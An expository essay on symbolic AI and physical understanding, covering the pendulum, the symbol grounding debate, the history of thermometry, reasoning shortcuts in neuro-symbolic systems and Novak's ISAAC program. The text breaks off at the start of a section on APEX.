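# Symbolic AI and Physical Understanding: Connecting Formulas to Pictures, Intuition and Measurement

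## Pictures, formulas and measurements in a physics argument

Symbolic artificial intelligence (symbolic AI) represents knowledge as explicit symbols, such as logical statements, equations and rules, and reasons by manipulating those symbols according to stated rules. Physics looks like a natural subject for it because physicists write down much of what they know as equations, which computers have long been good at rearranging and solving.

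A physics argument has other parts, though. A physicist starts from a real situation, forms a simplified picture of it, writes equations for the picture, and tests the result against rough reasoning and finally against measurement. Researchers have tried to get computers to make these connections since the mechanics programs of the 1970s, but progress was slower than with the algebra. Since 2026, language models (defined below) have solved most well-posed physics problems, meaning questions whose stated conditions fix one answer. Turning a situation into such a question and checking the answer against the world are different tasks from solving it. The pendulum is a simple example that includes all these steps.

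### The picture

A lead weight hangs on a thread from a ceiling hook. If we pull it aside and let go, how long does it take to swing over and back?

To answer, a physicist replaces the object with a physical picture, a simplified description that includes only the objects, forces and motions that matter. Here the picture is a single point of mass m on a weightless string of length L that does not stretch, with no air. Each of these simplifications ignores something real. *Effect of the spherical Earth on a simple pendulum* (2003) lists several of the neglected effects, including the mass of the wire, the size of the bob, the slow decay of the swing and the buoyancy of the air. It also lists the roundness of the Earth, which changes the effective strength of gravity by a fraction of roughly the string's length divided by the Earth's radius. For a one-metre string that is about one part in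 six million, so ignoring it is safe.

### An argument from units

Physicists can find part of the answer before writing an equation of motion. They often use an intuitive argument, which gives or checks a result without a full derivation. It is a short argument from symmetry, scaling, limiting cases or a thought experiment. For the pendulum, the standard intuitive argument is dimensional analysis, which the physicist Percy Bridgman worked through in *Dimensional Analysis* (1922).

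List what the time of swing might depend on: the length L, the mass m, the acceleration of gravity g and the angle θ₀ at which the swing starts. Whatever the true relation is, it must stay true when we change units. If we switch from kilograms to pounds, the number for the mass changes and the number for the time does not, and nothing else on the list contains a mass that could compensate. So the mass cannot appear. Switching from metres to feet changes the numbers for L and g in the same proportion, so they can appear only as the ratio L/g. That ratio has units of seconds squared, and we need seconds, so we take its square root. The angle has no dimensions and may enter in any way at all. The result is

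T = √(L/g) × (some function of θ₀).

A pendulum with a string four times as long therefore has twice the period, provided the starting angle is the same. In a teaching essay from MIT OpenCourseWare, sixteen different pendulum solutions reduce to two when time is measured in units of √(L/g), and those two differ only in their starting angle.

Dimensional analysis leaves a function undetermined. Bridgman could say that it is nearly constant and about 2π only because he knew the answer from mechanics. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, find the same gap when the formula is checked by physical reasoning. All bodies fall with the same acceleration, so the pendulum's mass should not affect its period. A longer pendulum covers a longer arc under the same acceleration, so it should swing more slowly. The textbook formula meets both expectations, but so would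 √(L/g) multiplied by any other positive number.

A less obvious weakness of the method is that it depends on listing the right quantities. Bridgman tried it on two bodies orbiting each other and at first left out the gravitational constant, which seemed reasonable because it never varies. No formula for the period then exists, because masses and a distance cannot combine into a time. That omission is obvious at once, but Bridgman worried about cases where it would not be. He concluded from another example, a vibrating drop of liquid, that choosing the variables takes "a considerable background of physical experience". The pendulum requires it too. John Denker's online notes, also titled *Dimensional Analysis*, point out that the amplitude is also a relevant length, and that we may leave it out only because small swings all take the same time, a fact about pendulums that we cannot get from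 units.

### The derivation and its limits

To get the missing number we need equations. Gravity pulls the bob down with force mg. The string can pull only along its own length, so the force that moves the bob along its arc is the remaining part of gravity, mg sin θ, directed back towards the lowest point. Newton's second law then gives m L d²θ/dt² = −mg sin θ. The mass cancels, as the argument from units required, and

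d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

This equation has no solution in elementary functions. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is very close to θ (the sine of 0.1 is 0.0998), so textbooks put θ in its place. The equation then asks for a function whose second derivative is a negative multiple of the function itself, and a cosine has that property: θ = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t). A cosine repeats each time the quantity inside it grows by 2π. Hence

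T = 2π√(L/g),

which is about 2.01 seconds for a string of one metre.

The final formula does not show its regime of validity, the range of conditions in which it is accurate enough to use. Lima and Arun (2006), in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, find this range by going back to the equation before the approximation. Conservation of energy gives the speed of the bob at every angle, and adding up the time over a quarter of the swing gives an exact integral for the period, which a computer can evaluate to any accuracy. The small-angle formula differs from this exact period by 0.1% at a starting angle of 7°, by 0.5% at 16° and by 15.3% at 90°. Daniel Bernoulli's correction of 1749 multiplies the period by 1 + θ₀²/16. At 30°, or 0.524 radians, the correction is 1.7%, and the one-metre pendulum takes 2.04 seconds instead of 2.01. A clock designed with the simple formula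 for a pendulum swinging at 30° would lose nearly 25 minutes a day.

Whether 30° counts as a small angle therefore depends on what the answer is for. Lima and Arun chose a standard of 0.1% because that is the typical error of a stopwatch measurement. An astronomer would want a stricter one.

### Timing real pendulums

Galileo knew only that a pendulum's period grows as the square root of its length. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens derived the full relation in 1659, according to *Huygens and the Beginnings of Rational Mechanics* (2014), lecture notes for a course by the philosopher of science George Smith. The relation is awkward to test because predicting a period requires the value of g, and the best way to measure g was to time a pendulum.

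The formula can be tested because a single value of g has to fit every measurement. Pendulums of different lengths must give the same value, and so must devices described by a different theory. Huygens got 980.9 cm/s² from an ordinary pendulum and about 979 from a conical pendulum, whose bob moves in a circle. The conical pendulum would also have given 980.9 had he carried his arithmetic further. The modern value for Paris is 980.97, and the best figure before Huygens was 935. Two such measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely if either formula had the wrong factor in front.

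Huygens's instructions for a 1686 sea voyage, discussed by Smith (2014) in *Philosophy 167*, show what it took to get a real pendulum to match the picture. The observer was to hang a small copper or lead ball on a silk thread, wax the thread so that it would not untwist and lengthen, and keep the swing to two or three thumb widths, because the picture is valid only for small swings. The observer was then to adjust the length until the ball stayed in step with a clock for half an hour. Smith estimates an error of one part in 1,500 to 2,300.

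Lima and Arun faced the same problem above 40°, where earlier measurements had strayed from the exact theory. They attributed the discrepancy to air resistance, so they used a dense lead cylinder of 0.4 kg. They hung it on 1.5 metres of cotton sewing thread, because nylon stretched, and timed it with a laser beam. This pendulum was more like the one in the picture, and its periods came closer to the exact curve. Nelson and Olsson (1986), in *Pendulum*, instead calculated corrections for what the simple picture omits, and determined g to four significant figures in a simple laboratory experiment.

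A mismatch between a formula and a measurement is not enough to identify the cause. When the French astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum to Cayenne, near the equator, he had to make it 2.8 mm shorter than in Paris for it to beat seconds. He might have blamed the thread, the clock or the formula, but the cause was that gravity is about 0.3% weaker there.

### Which steps have rules

Redish and Kuo (2014), in *Language of physics, language of math*, divide the use of mathematics in physics into four kinds of work, all of which appear in the pendulum example. Modelling is the step from the situation to a picture and then to equations, including the choice of what to ignore. Derivation, which they call processing, is the manipulation that leads from the equations to a result. Interpretation is reading that result as a statement about the situation, and validation is checking that the assumptions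 and results fit the physical system. Redish and Kuo warn that the four do not always come in that order. The small-angle approximation, for instance, is a modelling decision made halfway through the derivation.

Only the derivation has formal rules. A formal system consists of a set of symbols, rules for combining them into expressions, some starting expressions, and rules for producing new expressions from old ones. The rules refer only to the shapes of the symbols, so a person or machine can apply them without knowing what the symbols stand for. For example, cancelling m from both sides of the pendulum equation is correct whether m is a mass or a price. The rules allow many possible steps at each point, most of them useless, so a good part of the skill in a derivation is choosing which step to take.

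Replacing sin θ with θ is a different kind of step, because the equation sin θ = θ is false for every angle except zero. The replacement depends on a judgement that the swing is small and the error tolerable.

Interpreting the result requires the same kind of knowledge. Huygens and his contemporaries measured a pendulum's time of swing over a single arc, while we measure it over and back. A reader who confused the two conventions would be wrong by a factor of two, even if every formula was correct.

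Redish and Kuo give an example from a university class. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the textbook equation sets the energy of the fastest electrons equal to hf − Φ, where hf is the energy of one particle of light and Φ is the energy that binds the electron. The instructor described light that released no electrons and asked what light of longer wavelength, which carries less energy per particle, would do. Nearly a quarter of the class answered that electrons would now come out. They reasoned that hf − Φ had been zero and would no longer be zero after the change. But it would be negative, and the equation applies only when hf − Φ is positive, a condition that textbooks rarely state.

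Redish and Kuo show how to write the missing condition into the formula by multiplying by a function that is zero whenever hf − Φ is negative. Any particular piece of physical judgement can probably become a rule in this way, but somebody still has to notice that the rule is missing.

Engineers who simulate physical systems distinguish verification from validation, which Roache (1998), borrowing from earlier writers, describes as "solving the equations right" and "solving the right equations" respectively. In a physics argument, verification means checking that the steps of a derivation follow from its assumptions. For the pendulum, we can substitute the cosine into the small-angle equation and see that it fits. That check succeeds however real pendulums behave. If we release the weight at 60°, the derivation is still sound, but the true period is 7% longer than the formula gives. A machine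 can do all of the verification, and proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof, are built for this. Validation requires a measurement, such as timing a real pendulum.

### Machines that handle symbols

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns, arranged into expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. By "necessary" they meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and by "sufficient" that any such system that is large enough can be organised to show general intelligence. They presented this claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis,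 as an empirical one that could be false.

In the term "physical symbol system", "physical" means that the system obeys the laws of nature and that engineers can build it out of components. It also means that the symbols need not be the ones people use. The word does not refer to subject matter, so a program that plays chess or files tax returns is as much a physical symbol system as one that solves mechanics problems.

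Newell and Simon say that an expression designates an object if a system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. A program that stores the letter L and has no ruler, camera or motor meets that condition for the number in its memory, but hardly for the thread on the hook. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad later gave the name "symbol grounding problem" to the question of how such a program's symbols could come to stand for threads.

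Most recent systems are instead language models or agents built on them. A language model is a neural network that developers train mainly to predict text and then train further to answer questions and solve problems. Developers don't write out its rules; it stores what it learns in a very large set of numbers. It can still read and write symbols, including equations. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as code execution and web search, which it uses over many steps.

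Any of these machines can produce T = 2π√(L/g), so we can learn little from the formula about how much of the physics the machine did. If we type the small-angle equation into an algebra program, it returns the cosine, but somebody has already reduced the lead weight to a point, left out the air and decided that the swing is small. Somebody will still have to hang up the weight and time it. For each system, we need to ask which of these steps the machine did and which people did.

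## How a symbol gets its meaning: Harnad's dictionary and the thermometer

T stood for a time in the pendulum formula, but it stands for a temperature in the gas law PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. An algebra program handles both in the same way, so something outside the algebra has to determine that we read one T off a clock and the other off a thermometer. This is called grounding, and it connects a symbol to the thing in the world it stands for by some means other than the symbol's relations to other symbols.

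Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for decades about how a machine's symbols could be grounded. Physicists solved a narrower version of the problem much earlier, when they worked out how to measure temperature without an existing scale.

### The room and the dictionary

Much of the debate about machines starts from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. He does what a computer running the same program would do, without understanding the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

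Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned this into an argument about meaning. It runs as follows.

1. A symbol system manipulates tokens by explicit rules that refer only to the tokens' shapes.
2. It can do so without any access to what the tokens mean, as Searle does in the room.
3. Any meaning we find in its tokens therefore comes from us, like the meaning of the words in a printed book.
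4. The symbols in our own heads are different. When we think of a horse, nobody else has to interpret the thought.
5. So thinking cannot consist of symbol manipulation alone.

Harnad's illustration is a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. An adult might just manage to learn the language from it, as codebreakers sometimes decipher an ancient script, because the adult already has one language and knows what people tend to write about. Somebody with no first language would go from one meaningless string to the next for ever. Harnad added in a footnote that even the whole of Chinese literature would not make the task possible. Thirty years later that footnote became central to the debate, because developers were training language models on something close to a whole literature.

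Harnad meant his argument for theories of the mind, and he saw no reason to demand intrinsic meaning of a program that does its job without it. Some symbols also need no grounding. The blog post *Chess pieces, dog smells, and the symbol-grounding problem* points out that someone who knows how a rook may move knows everything that "rook" means, whether the piece is a carved castle or a coin. The symbols of physics do need grounding. Someone who knew every equation containing T, and nothing else, could not pick a thermometer out of a drawer of instruments.

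### Replies to the room

Searle printed several replies with his argument, including the systems reply, according to which he is only one part of the machine and the understanding belongs to the whole, including the book and the paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. Defenders can say that the memorised program might amount to a second mind in his head, of which he would be unaware, but they have no independent evidence for one.

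The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle objected that the camera signals would reach him in the room as still more symbols. Harnad agreed with the robot reply that the computer's symbols lack contact with the world, but thought it a mistake to treat the senses as accessories that engineers could add to a finished symbol system. In his view, picking out the objects that the symbols refer to is nearly the whole problem of cognition.

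The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland questioned the intuition behind Searle's argument in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990). They imagined a man waving a bar magnet in a dark room. Maxwell's theory implies that the moving magnet gives off electromagnetic waves, and that light consists of such waves, yet the room stays dark. This doesn't show that light has nothing to do with electromagnetism, because the man is waving the magnet about a hundred million million times too slowly to produce visible light. Similarly, a man shuffling paper by hand may be a poor guide to what a program does at full speed and scale. This reply weakens Searle's case without showing that any program does understand. It is less effective against Harnad's dictionary argument, because looking up definitions faster still leads only to more definitions.

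### Harnad's way out

Harnad proposed a hybrid system built from the senses upward. Its lowest level holds what he called iconic representations, which are copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses. These let the system judge whether two horses look alike, but not recognize that both are horses. For that it needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that distinguish horses from anything they might be confused with. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn these features from examples and corrections. The system attaches the name "horse" to the resulting categorical representation.

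Symbols form the top level. Suppose a system has learned to recognise horses and, separately, stripes. Given the description "zebra = horse with stripes", it could identify a zebra the first time it saw one. The new word inherits its grounding from the old ones. Much of the vocabulary of physics works this way. For example, anyone who can measure distance and time can measure speed from its definition.

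In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière object that Harnad has only linked one internal representation to another, without explaining what makes the sensory representations about horses. Harnad's paper partly answers this. He describes the link to the object as causal, built up through a history of dealings with such objects, and proposes testing whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He admits that passing this test would not guarantee subjective meaning.

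Temperature is a harder case than horses. We can feel that one thing is hotter than another, but no sensation corresponds to 50 degrees. The same lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in cold water and cold to one that has been in hot water.

### Choosing a thermometer before there was a scale

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how physicists dealt with this. We cannot see temperature, so we infer it from something we can see, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference requires a law that connects height to temperature. To test that law, we would have to know the temperature by some other means, and any other thermometer raises the same question. Philosophers of science call this the problem of coordination. We seem to need measurements to find out what a quantity is, but we also seem to need to know what it is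 before we can decide what measures it.

If three thermometers contain different liquids, and we mark each one 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water and divide the space between into equal parts, they will agree at 0 and 100 but can disagree in between. Chang reproduces figures from an 1836 textbook by the French physicist Gabriel Lamé in which an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26 when a mercury thermometer reads 50. We can't tell from the marks which one is right.

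Even the fixed points at the ends of the scale took work to establish. Before numbered thermometers, people used thermoscopes, which show only whether something is hotter or colder than before. People trusted them at first because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch, and later trusted them over touch where the two disagreed. Thermoscopes showed that certain events, such as ice melting, always happened at about the same level, so instrument makers adopted these as fixed points. Better thermometers, which relied on a fixed boiling point, then showed that it varied slightly. The chemist Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at about 101.2 degrees in a glass vessel when it boiled at 100 in a metal one. Physicists kept the scale. A Royal Society committee had already recommended in 1777 that makers use the steam above the water, which was much steadier.

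The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tested the middle of the scale by mixing hot and cold water. Equal weights of water at 0 and at 100 degrees should settle at 50 if each degree takes the same amount of heat. Mercury thermometers read closest to 50, so De Luc declared mercury the best fluid. His critics replied that water might need more heat per degree at some temperatures than at others. We now know that the variation is only about 1%, but De Luc could not have established this without the thermometer he was trying to justify.

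In the 1840s the French experimenter Victor Regnault tested types of thermometer without relying on any theory of heat. He checked whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other, as any reliable type should. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Thermometers that used the pressure of air agreed closely, even when he filled them with air of different densities. This ruled out mercury as a standard for precise work, but it did not prove that air was correct, because instruments can agree with each other on a scale whose degrees are unevenly spaced.

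William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used theory to define temperature without referring to any particular substance. In an ideal engine that takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂, T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂. Nobody can build an ideal engine, but the theory also predicts that an ideal gas keeps its temperature when it seeps through a porous plug, and that its pressure would give the temperature exactly. Thomson and James Joule pushed real gases through a plug, measured the small change in temperature, and used it to work out how far an air thermometer departs from the ideal scale.

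They measured that change with ordinary thermometers, whose own readings were in question. The procedure was still sound because the corrections were small, so errors in them were smaller still, and a corrected thermometer could be used for the next round. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Each stage uses a standard known to be imperfect to build a better one, which may then be used to correct the first. Since 2019 the unit of temperature has been defined by a fixed value of the Boltzmann constant, which converts temperature into energy, and laboratories compare several kinds of thermometer based on different physics.

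A thermoscope fixes only the order of temperatures, so the degrees can be stretched anywhere on the scale. Scientists gradually removed that freedom by correcting the scale so that different instruments and laws fit together, and T got its meaning from this process rather than from a definition or an act of pointing. This does not answer Harnad's question about how meaning begins, since the people who made the corrections could already feel heat and name things.

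### The octopus and the language model

Language models are not symbol systems in Harnad's strict sense, because they compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. But the linguists Bender and Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form (the text itself) has "a priori no way to learn meaning". In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. The octopus may write convincingly about coconuts, but it would have no way to connect the signal for "coconut" to an actual coconut.

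Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail when given a request it had no pattern for, such as how to build a coconut catapult. The prediction has not held up, since language models answer such questions well, as Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023. The rest of the argument does not depend on that prediction. Its strongest premise is that text is only one side of the relation between words and things, and that studying one side, however closely, cannot reveal the other.

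The main objection is that people who live in the world wrote the text, so the patterns in it depend on how the world is. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus example is most persuasive if only causal or informational links can ground a symbol. Another possibility is that symbols are grounded by sharing a structure with the things they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed language models a few colour words with the numerical codes that screens use for those colours, then asked for the codes of other colour words. The largest model did well, which suggests that its vectors for colour words have roughly the same arrangement as the colours. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews similar results for images, where a simple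 linear transformation can map the vectors of a language model onto those of a separately trained vision model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that shared structure is not enough by itself, because it is too easy to find some mapping between two sets of things. Patel and Pavlick had to supply examples, but they needed only a few, much as two fixed points and a rule for dividing the space between them determine every reading on a thermometer.

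Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore add two conditions for a state inside a system to refer to something. The state must carry information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and training or evolution must have selected the state because it does. They argue that language models can meet the first condition by testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their words refer to it because they learned those words from others, who had learned them the same way. Models can meet the second condition through the later stage of training, in which people rank answers partly for truthfulness. If training preserves an internal state because it leads to true answers, the state's function is to track facts, and it can fail to do so.

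Harnad rejects the first step. He thinks words can pass on other people's experience only to someone who has grounded enough words directly, and that a model has grounded none. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the second. A frog whose eye mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry, so evolution selected frogs by how well they caught real flies. Training selects a model by whether human raters approve of its output, and the raters are the ones connected to the world. This seems to me the better of the two objections for ordinary chatbots, but it is weaker when the training reward comes from something other than an opinion, such as whether a robot arm picks up the cup. For this reason, Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, regard robots trained on images, language and action together as the most interesting new cases.

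A reader of that post made the more basic complaint that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that a more complicated set of causes changes nothing in principle. The two philosophers do not claim that reference amounts to understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference is worth if it is not evidence of understanding. Reference is worth something in physics. A thermometer is useful even though it understands nothing, and we can ask whether its reading is about the temperature of the room or only about the sunlight falling on it.

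*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's reference, the thing it refers to, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. Models trained on text may have sense without reference. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that models avoid the grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded, but cannot add to that grounding. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) holds that if models refer at all, they do so through the relations among their representations.

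All of these positions allow that a model can use "temperature" correctly, because the text it learned from contains the results of two centuries of correction. They disagree about quantities that nobody has measured yet. For such a quantity, the model has no reports of measurements to draw on, and somebody has to do for the new symbol what Regnault and Thomson did for T.

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

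Engineers can state a version of this problem exactly for neuro-symbolic systems, which join a neural network to a symbolic reasoner, much as Harnad proposed. The network converts an image into symbols, such as "red light", and the reasoner applies fixed rules to them to produce an answer. Developers usually train the system only on the final answers, because labelling every symbol in every image is expensive. The system may then reach the right answers through symbols that do not mean what their names suggest. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, reviews this failure, known as a reasoning shortcut.

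Their simplest example uses two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The network reads the images, and the reasoner computes the XOR ("exclusive or") of the two readings, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Now suppose the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

| Digits shown | Correct XOR | Swapped reading | XOR of swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
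| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Every answer is correct. The table covers every possible case, so more examples cannot reveal the mistake, and nothing in training favours the right reading over the swapped one.

If the network reads each image separately and in the same way, swapping 0 and 1 is the only shortcut. Such a network can treat the digits in four ways: keep them, swap them, always report 0, or always report 1. The last two make the XOR always 0, which is wrong for mixed pairs. A network that reads both images together can report either matching pair when the digits match and either mixed pair when they differ. With two choices for each of the four possible pairs, it has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to get every answer right, and 15 of them misread at least one pair.

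Electric charge has the same structure. Like charges repel and unlike charges attract, so if we swapped "positive" and "negative" everywhere, every prediction of attraction or repulsion would stay correct. We therefore can't learn which kind is positive by observing the forces between charges. Benjamin Franklin settled the question by convention, calling the charge on rubbed glass positive.

A swap becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the symbols for another purpose. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving system with the rule that the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian will still stop the car whenever it should. If engineers then move the network to an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians.

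The surest remedy is to label some of the symbols directly. In the XOR case, labelling one image as a 1 rules out the swap, if the network reads all images the same way. Larger problems may need labels for every combination of symbols. A system can also depend on labels more than people realise. SATNet appeared to learn Sudoku from pictures of puzzles, but Topan (2022), in *On Symbol Grounding in Machine Learning*, recounts that it could not match the pictures to digits unless the training data revealed the digits' identities. Topan's solution was to have a network group the pictures by appearance before training on the puzzles.

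A second task can also break the symmetry. If we train the XOR system on AND as well, which is 1 only when both digits are 1, the swapped reading fails because it turns a pair of 1s into a pair of 0s. For addition, more examples may be enough. A network that has seen only "4 and 5 make 9" could be reading the digits as 3 and 6. Adding "5 and 5 make 10" forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Developers can sometimes add a rule instead, for instance that a traffic light is never red and green at once, but the rules of arithmetic are fixed.

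Other remedies need no extra labels, but they are less reliable. One requires the network to redraw the image from its symbols. This prevents it from using one symbol for two different digits, but not from swapping two symbols, since it can draw a 0 from the symbol "1" as easily as from "0". Marconato and colleagues report that none of the four remedies researchers have tried, including direct labels, removed every shortcut on a benchmark of real driving images.

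Where a shortcut remains, a system can at least show which of its symbols are in doubt. One method trains several networks on the same task to produce different readings that all give correct answers. In the driving example, their readings match for green lights but differ for pedestrians and red lights. A person then knows which symbols still need labels.

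## ISAAC: turning a textbook problem into equations

A neural network that learns to turn images into symbols may assign the wrong symbols and still give right answers. The mechanics programs of the 1970s were less prone to this mistake because a programmer wrote every rule that led from words to symbols. Gordon Novak wrote one of them, ISAAC, in 1975 at the University of Texas at Austin. It read a physics problem in English, set up and solved the equations, and drew a picture of the situation.

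Novak (1976) reports in *Computer Understanding of Physics Problems Stated in Natural Language* that ISAAC had solved twenty problems, most taken unedited from school and college textbooks. All twenty are in statics, the study of objects at rest, whereas NEWTON, a program from the same years, dealt with motion.

### The ladder problem

In one of the twenty problems, the foot of a 50-foot ladder rests in the corner between a wall and the floor. The ladder leans away from the wall, and a horizontal 30-foot rope ties its top to the wall. The ladder weighs 100 lb, and its centre of gravity, the point where its weight effectively acts, is 20 feet from the foot. A man weighing 150 lb is 10 feet from the top. The task is to find the tension in the rope.

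We can solve this by balancing torques. The torque of a force about a point is the force multiplied by the perpendicular distance from the point to the line along which the force acts. For an object at rest, the torques in one direction equal those in the other. We take torques about the foot of the ladder because the wall and the floor push on it there, and a force at the turning point has no torque.

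The top of the ladder is 30 feet out from the wall, so its height is √(50² − 30²) = 40 feet. Each foot along the ladder takes us 0.6 feet further from the wall. The ladder's weight therefore acts 20 × 0.6 = 12 feet out, and the man, who is 40 feet along the ladder, is 24 feet out. Both weights turn the ladder away from the wall, and the rope pulls it back with tension T at a height of 40 feet:

40T = (100 × 12) + (150 × 24) = 4,800

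So T = 120 lb, which is also the answer ISAAC printed.

The algebra is a single division. Most of the physics is in the term 150 × 24, which represents the man as a weight concentrated at one point and pulling straight down, leaving out his height, posture and grip on the rungs. Novak points out that the problem gives the man's distance from the top of the ladder but doesn't state that he is standing on it.

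### From sentences to equations

ISAAC first works out the grammar of each sentence and stores it as a semantic network, a web of labelled items joined by labelled links. It then finds the object each phrase refers to. Novak (1977), in *Representations of Knowledge in a Program for Solving Physics Problems*, gives the example "One end of a pole 10 ft long is supported by a man". From this sentence, ISAAC creates a pole with a length of 10 feet, a person, a location at one end of the pole, and a joint that connects the person to that location. This model contains only objects and their relations, so ISAAC can then discard the grammar. "A 150 lb man" and "the weight of a man is 150 lb" produce the same entry in the model.

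In the next stage, ISAAC assigns each object a canonical object, an idealised object that follows exact laws. There are seven kinds: lever, weight, spring, pivot, rope, surface and force. The ladder becomes a lever, meaning a rigid bar, and the wall and floor become smooth surfaces that can push only at right angles to themselves.

ISAAC can treat a person as a weight if an object holds them up, or as a pivot (a support) if they hold an object up. The ladder problem doesn't specify which applies to the man, so ISAAC checks whether the thing he touches already has a support. The floor, wall and rope hold up the ladder, so ISAAC infers that the ladder holds up the man and treats him as a weight.

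If ISAAC modeled the man as a pivot instead, his 150 lb weight would not appear in the equations, and he would exert unknown horizontal and vertical forces on the ladder. With the rope's tension and the pushes of the wall and floor, there would be five unknown forces and only three equations of balance, so they could not determine the tension.

Eugene Charniak's CARPS, an earlier program for calculus problems, skipped this stage. It attached the equation x² + y² = l² directly to the word "ladder", so it failed when a ladder had a different role in a problem.

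ISAAC also fills in what the textbook leaves out. If a problem gives no length for a pole, ISAAC creates a symbol for the length. If a problem asks what force will lift one end of a beam, ISAAC adds a pivot under the other end.

ISAAC then builds a geometric model by placing the objects on a plane, one at a time, so that their points of contact coincide. The ladder, rope and wall form a closed triangle, so a separate routine calculates the missing side and angles. It finds that the ladder makes an angle of 53.13° with the floor.

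For the ladder, ISAAC wrote thirteen equations, one of which was 0 = 0 because of a small flaw in its rule for walls. It took torques about the man's position, so the forces at the foot stayed in the calculation. The rope pulls 8 feet above him, the wall pushes equally hard 32 feet below him, and the floor's upward push of 250 lb acts 24 feet to one side. Including the ladder's own weight, the torque equation is 8T + 32T + 1,200 = 6,000, so again T = 120. On average, ISAAC wrote about ten equations for a problem that a skilled person would solve with two. Novak suggests in his thesis that people do the other steps without noticing, which would explain why teachers find them hard to teach.

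ISAAC draws the picture last, using the positions it has calculated. It attaches a person to the rest of the scene by the feet if the person is a weight and by the hands if the person is a pivot.

### How far the rules reached

The program took about ten seconds per problem. Novak needed 45 minutes to solve all twenty himself, and got two wrong through carelessness. But he had chosen the problems before writing most of the program, so solving them did not show that the program could solve others.

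To test that, a colleague picked five new statics problems from a somewhat harder textbook, and ISAAC could not complete any of them without changes. Its physics and geometry were adequate for four of the five. Most of the obstacles were language and everyday knowledge. The problems used 36 words that ISAAC did not have, and one required knowing that the ground supports a car at four wheels. By 1992 the total had grown to forty problems (Novak and Bulko, *Uses of Diagrams in Solving Physics Problems*, 1992).

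A larger vocabulary would not be enough to choose the right idealisation, because the choice can depend on the question. Suppose the same man stands on the floor and we pull him forward by a rope at shoulder height, 5 feet up. A point cannot fall over, so to find out whether he will, we can't treat him as a point weight, as we did on the ladder. We need to know where his feet are, and we treat him as a lever that turns about his toes. If his weight of 150 lb acts half a foot behind his toes, he begins to tip when the pull exceeds 15 lb, because 15 × 5 = 150 × 0.5.

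ISAAC's canonical objects included a lever, but its rule for people was based only on what supports what, and it could model a person only as a weight or a pivot. Novak had the same difficulty with cars. In one of his original problems, a car on a bridge could be treated as a single point, but one of the five new problems asked for the force on each wheel, which required treating the car as a lever with axles.

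Novak argued that choosing canonical objects is the main skill a physics class teaches, mostly through examples, and that people who are "bad" at physics have failed to learn it from those examples.

### Several models of one object

ISAAC allowed each object only one idealisation per problem. Its successor, APEX, removed this limit. *Representation of Models for Expert Problem Solving in Physics* (Kook and Novak, 1991) introduced "views", which link a real object to an idealised one and include instructions for calculating the properties of one from those of the other. An object can have several views at once.

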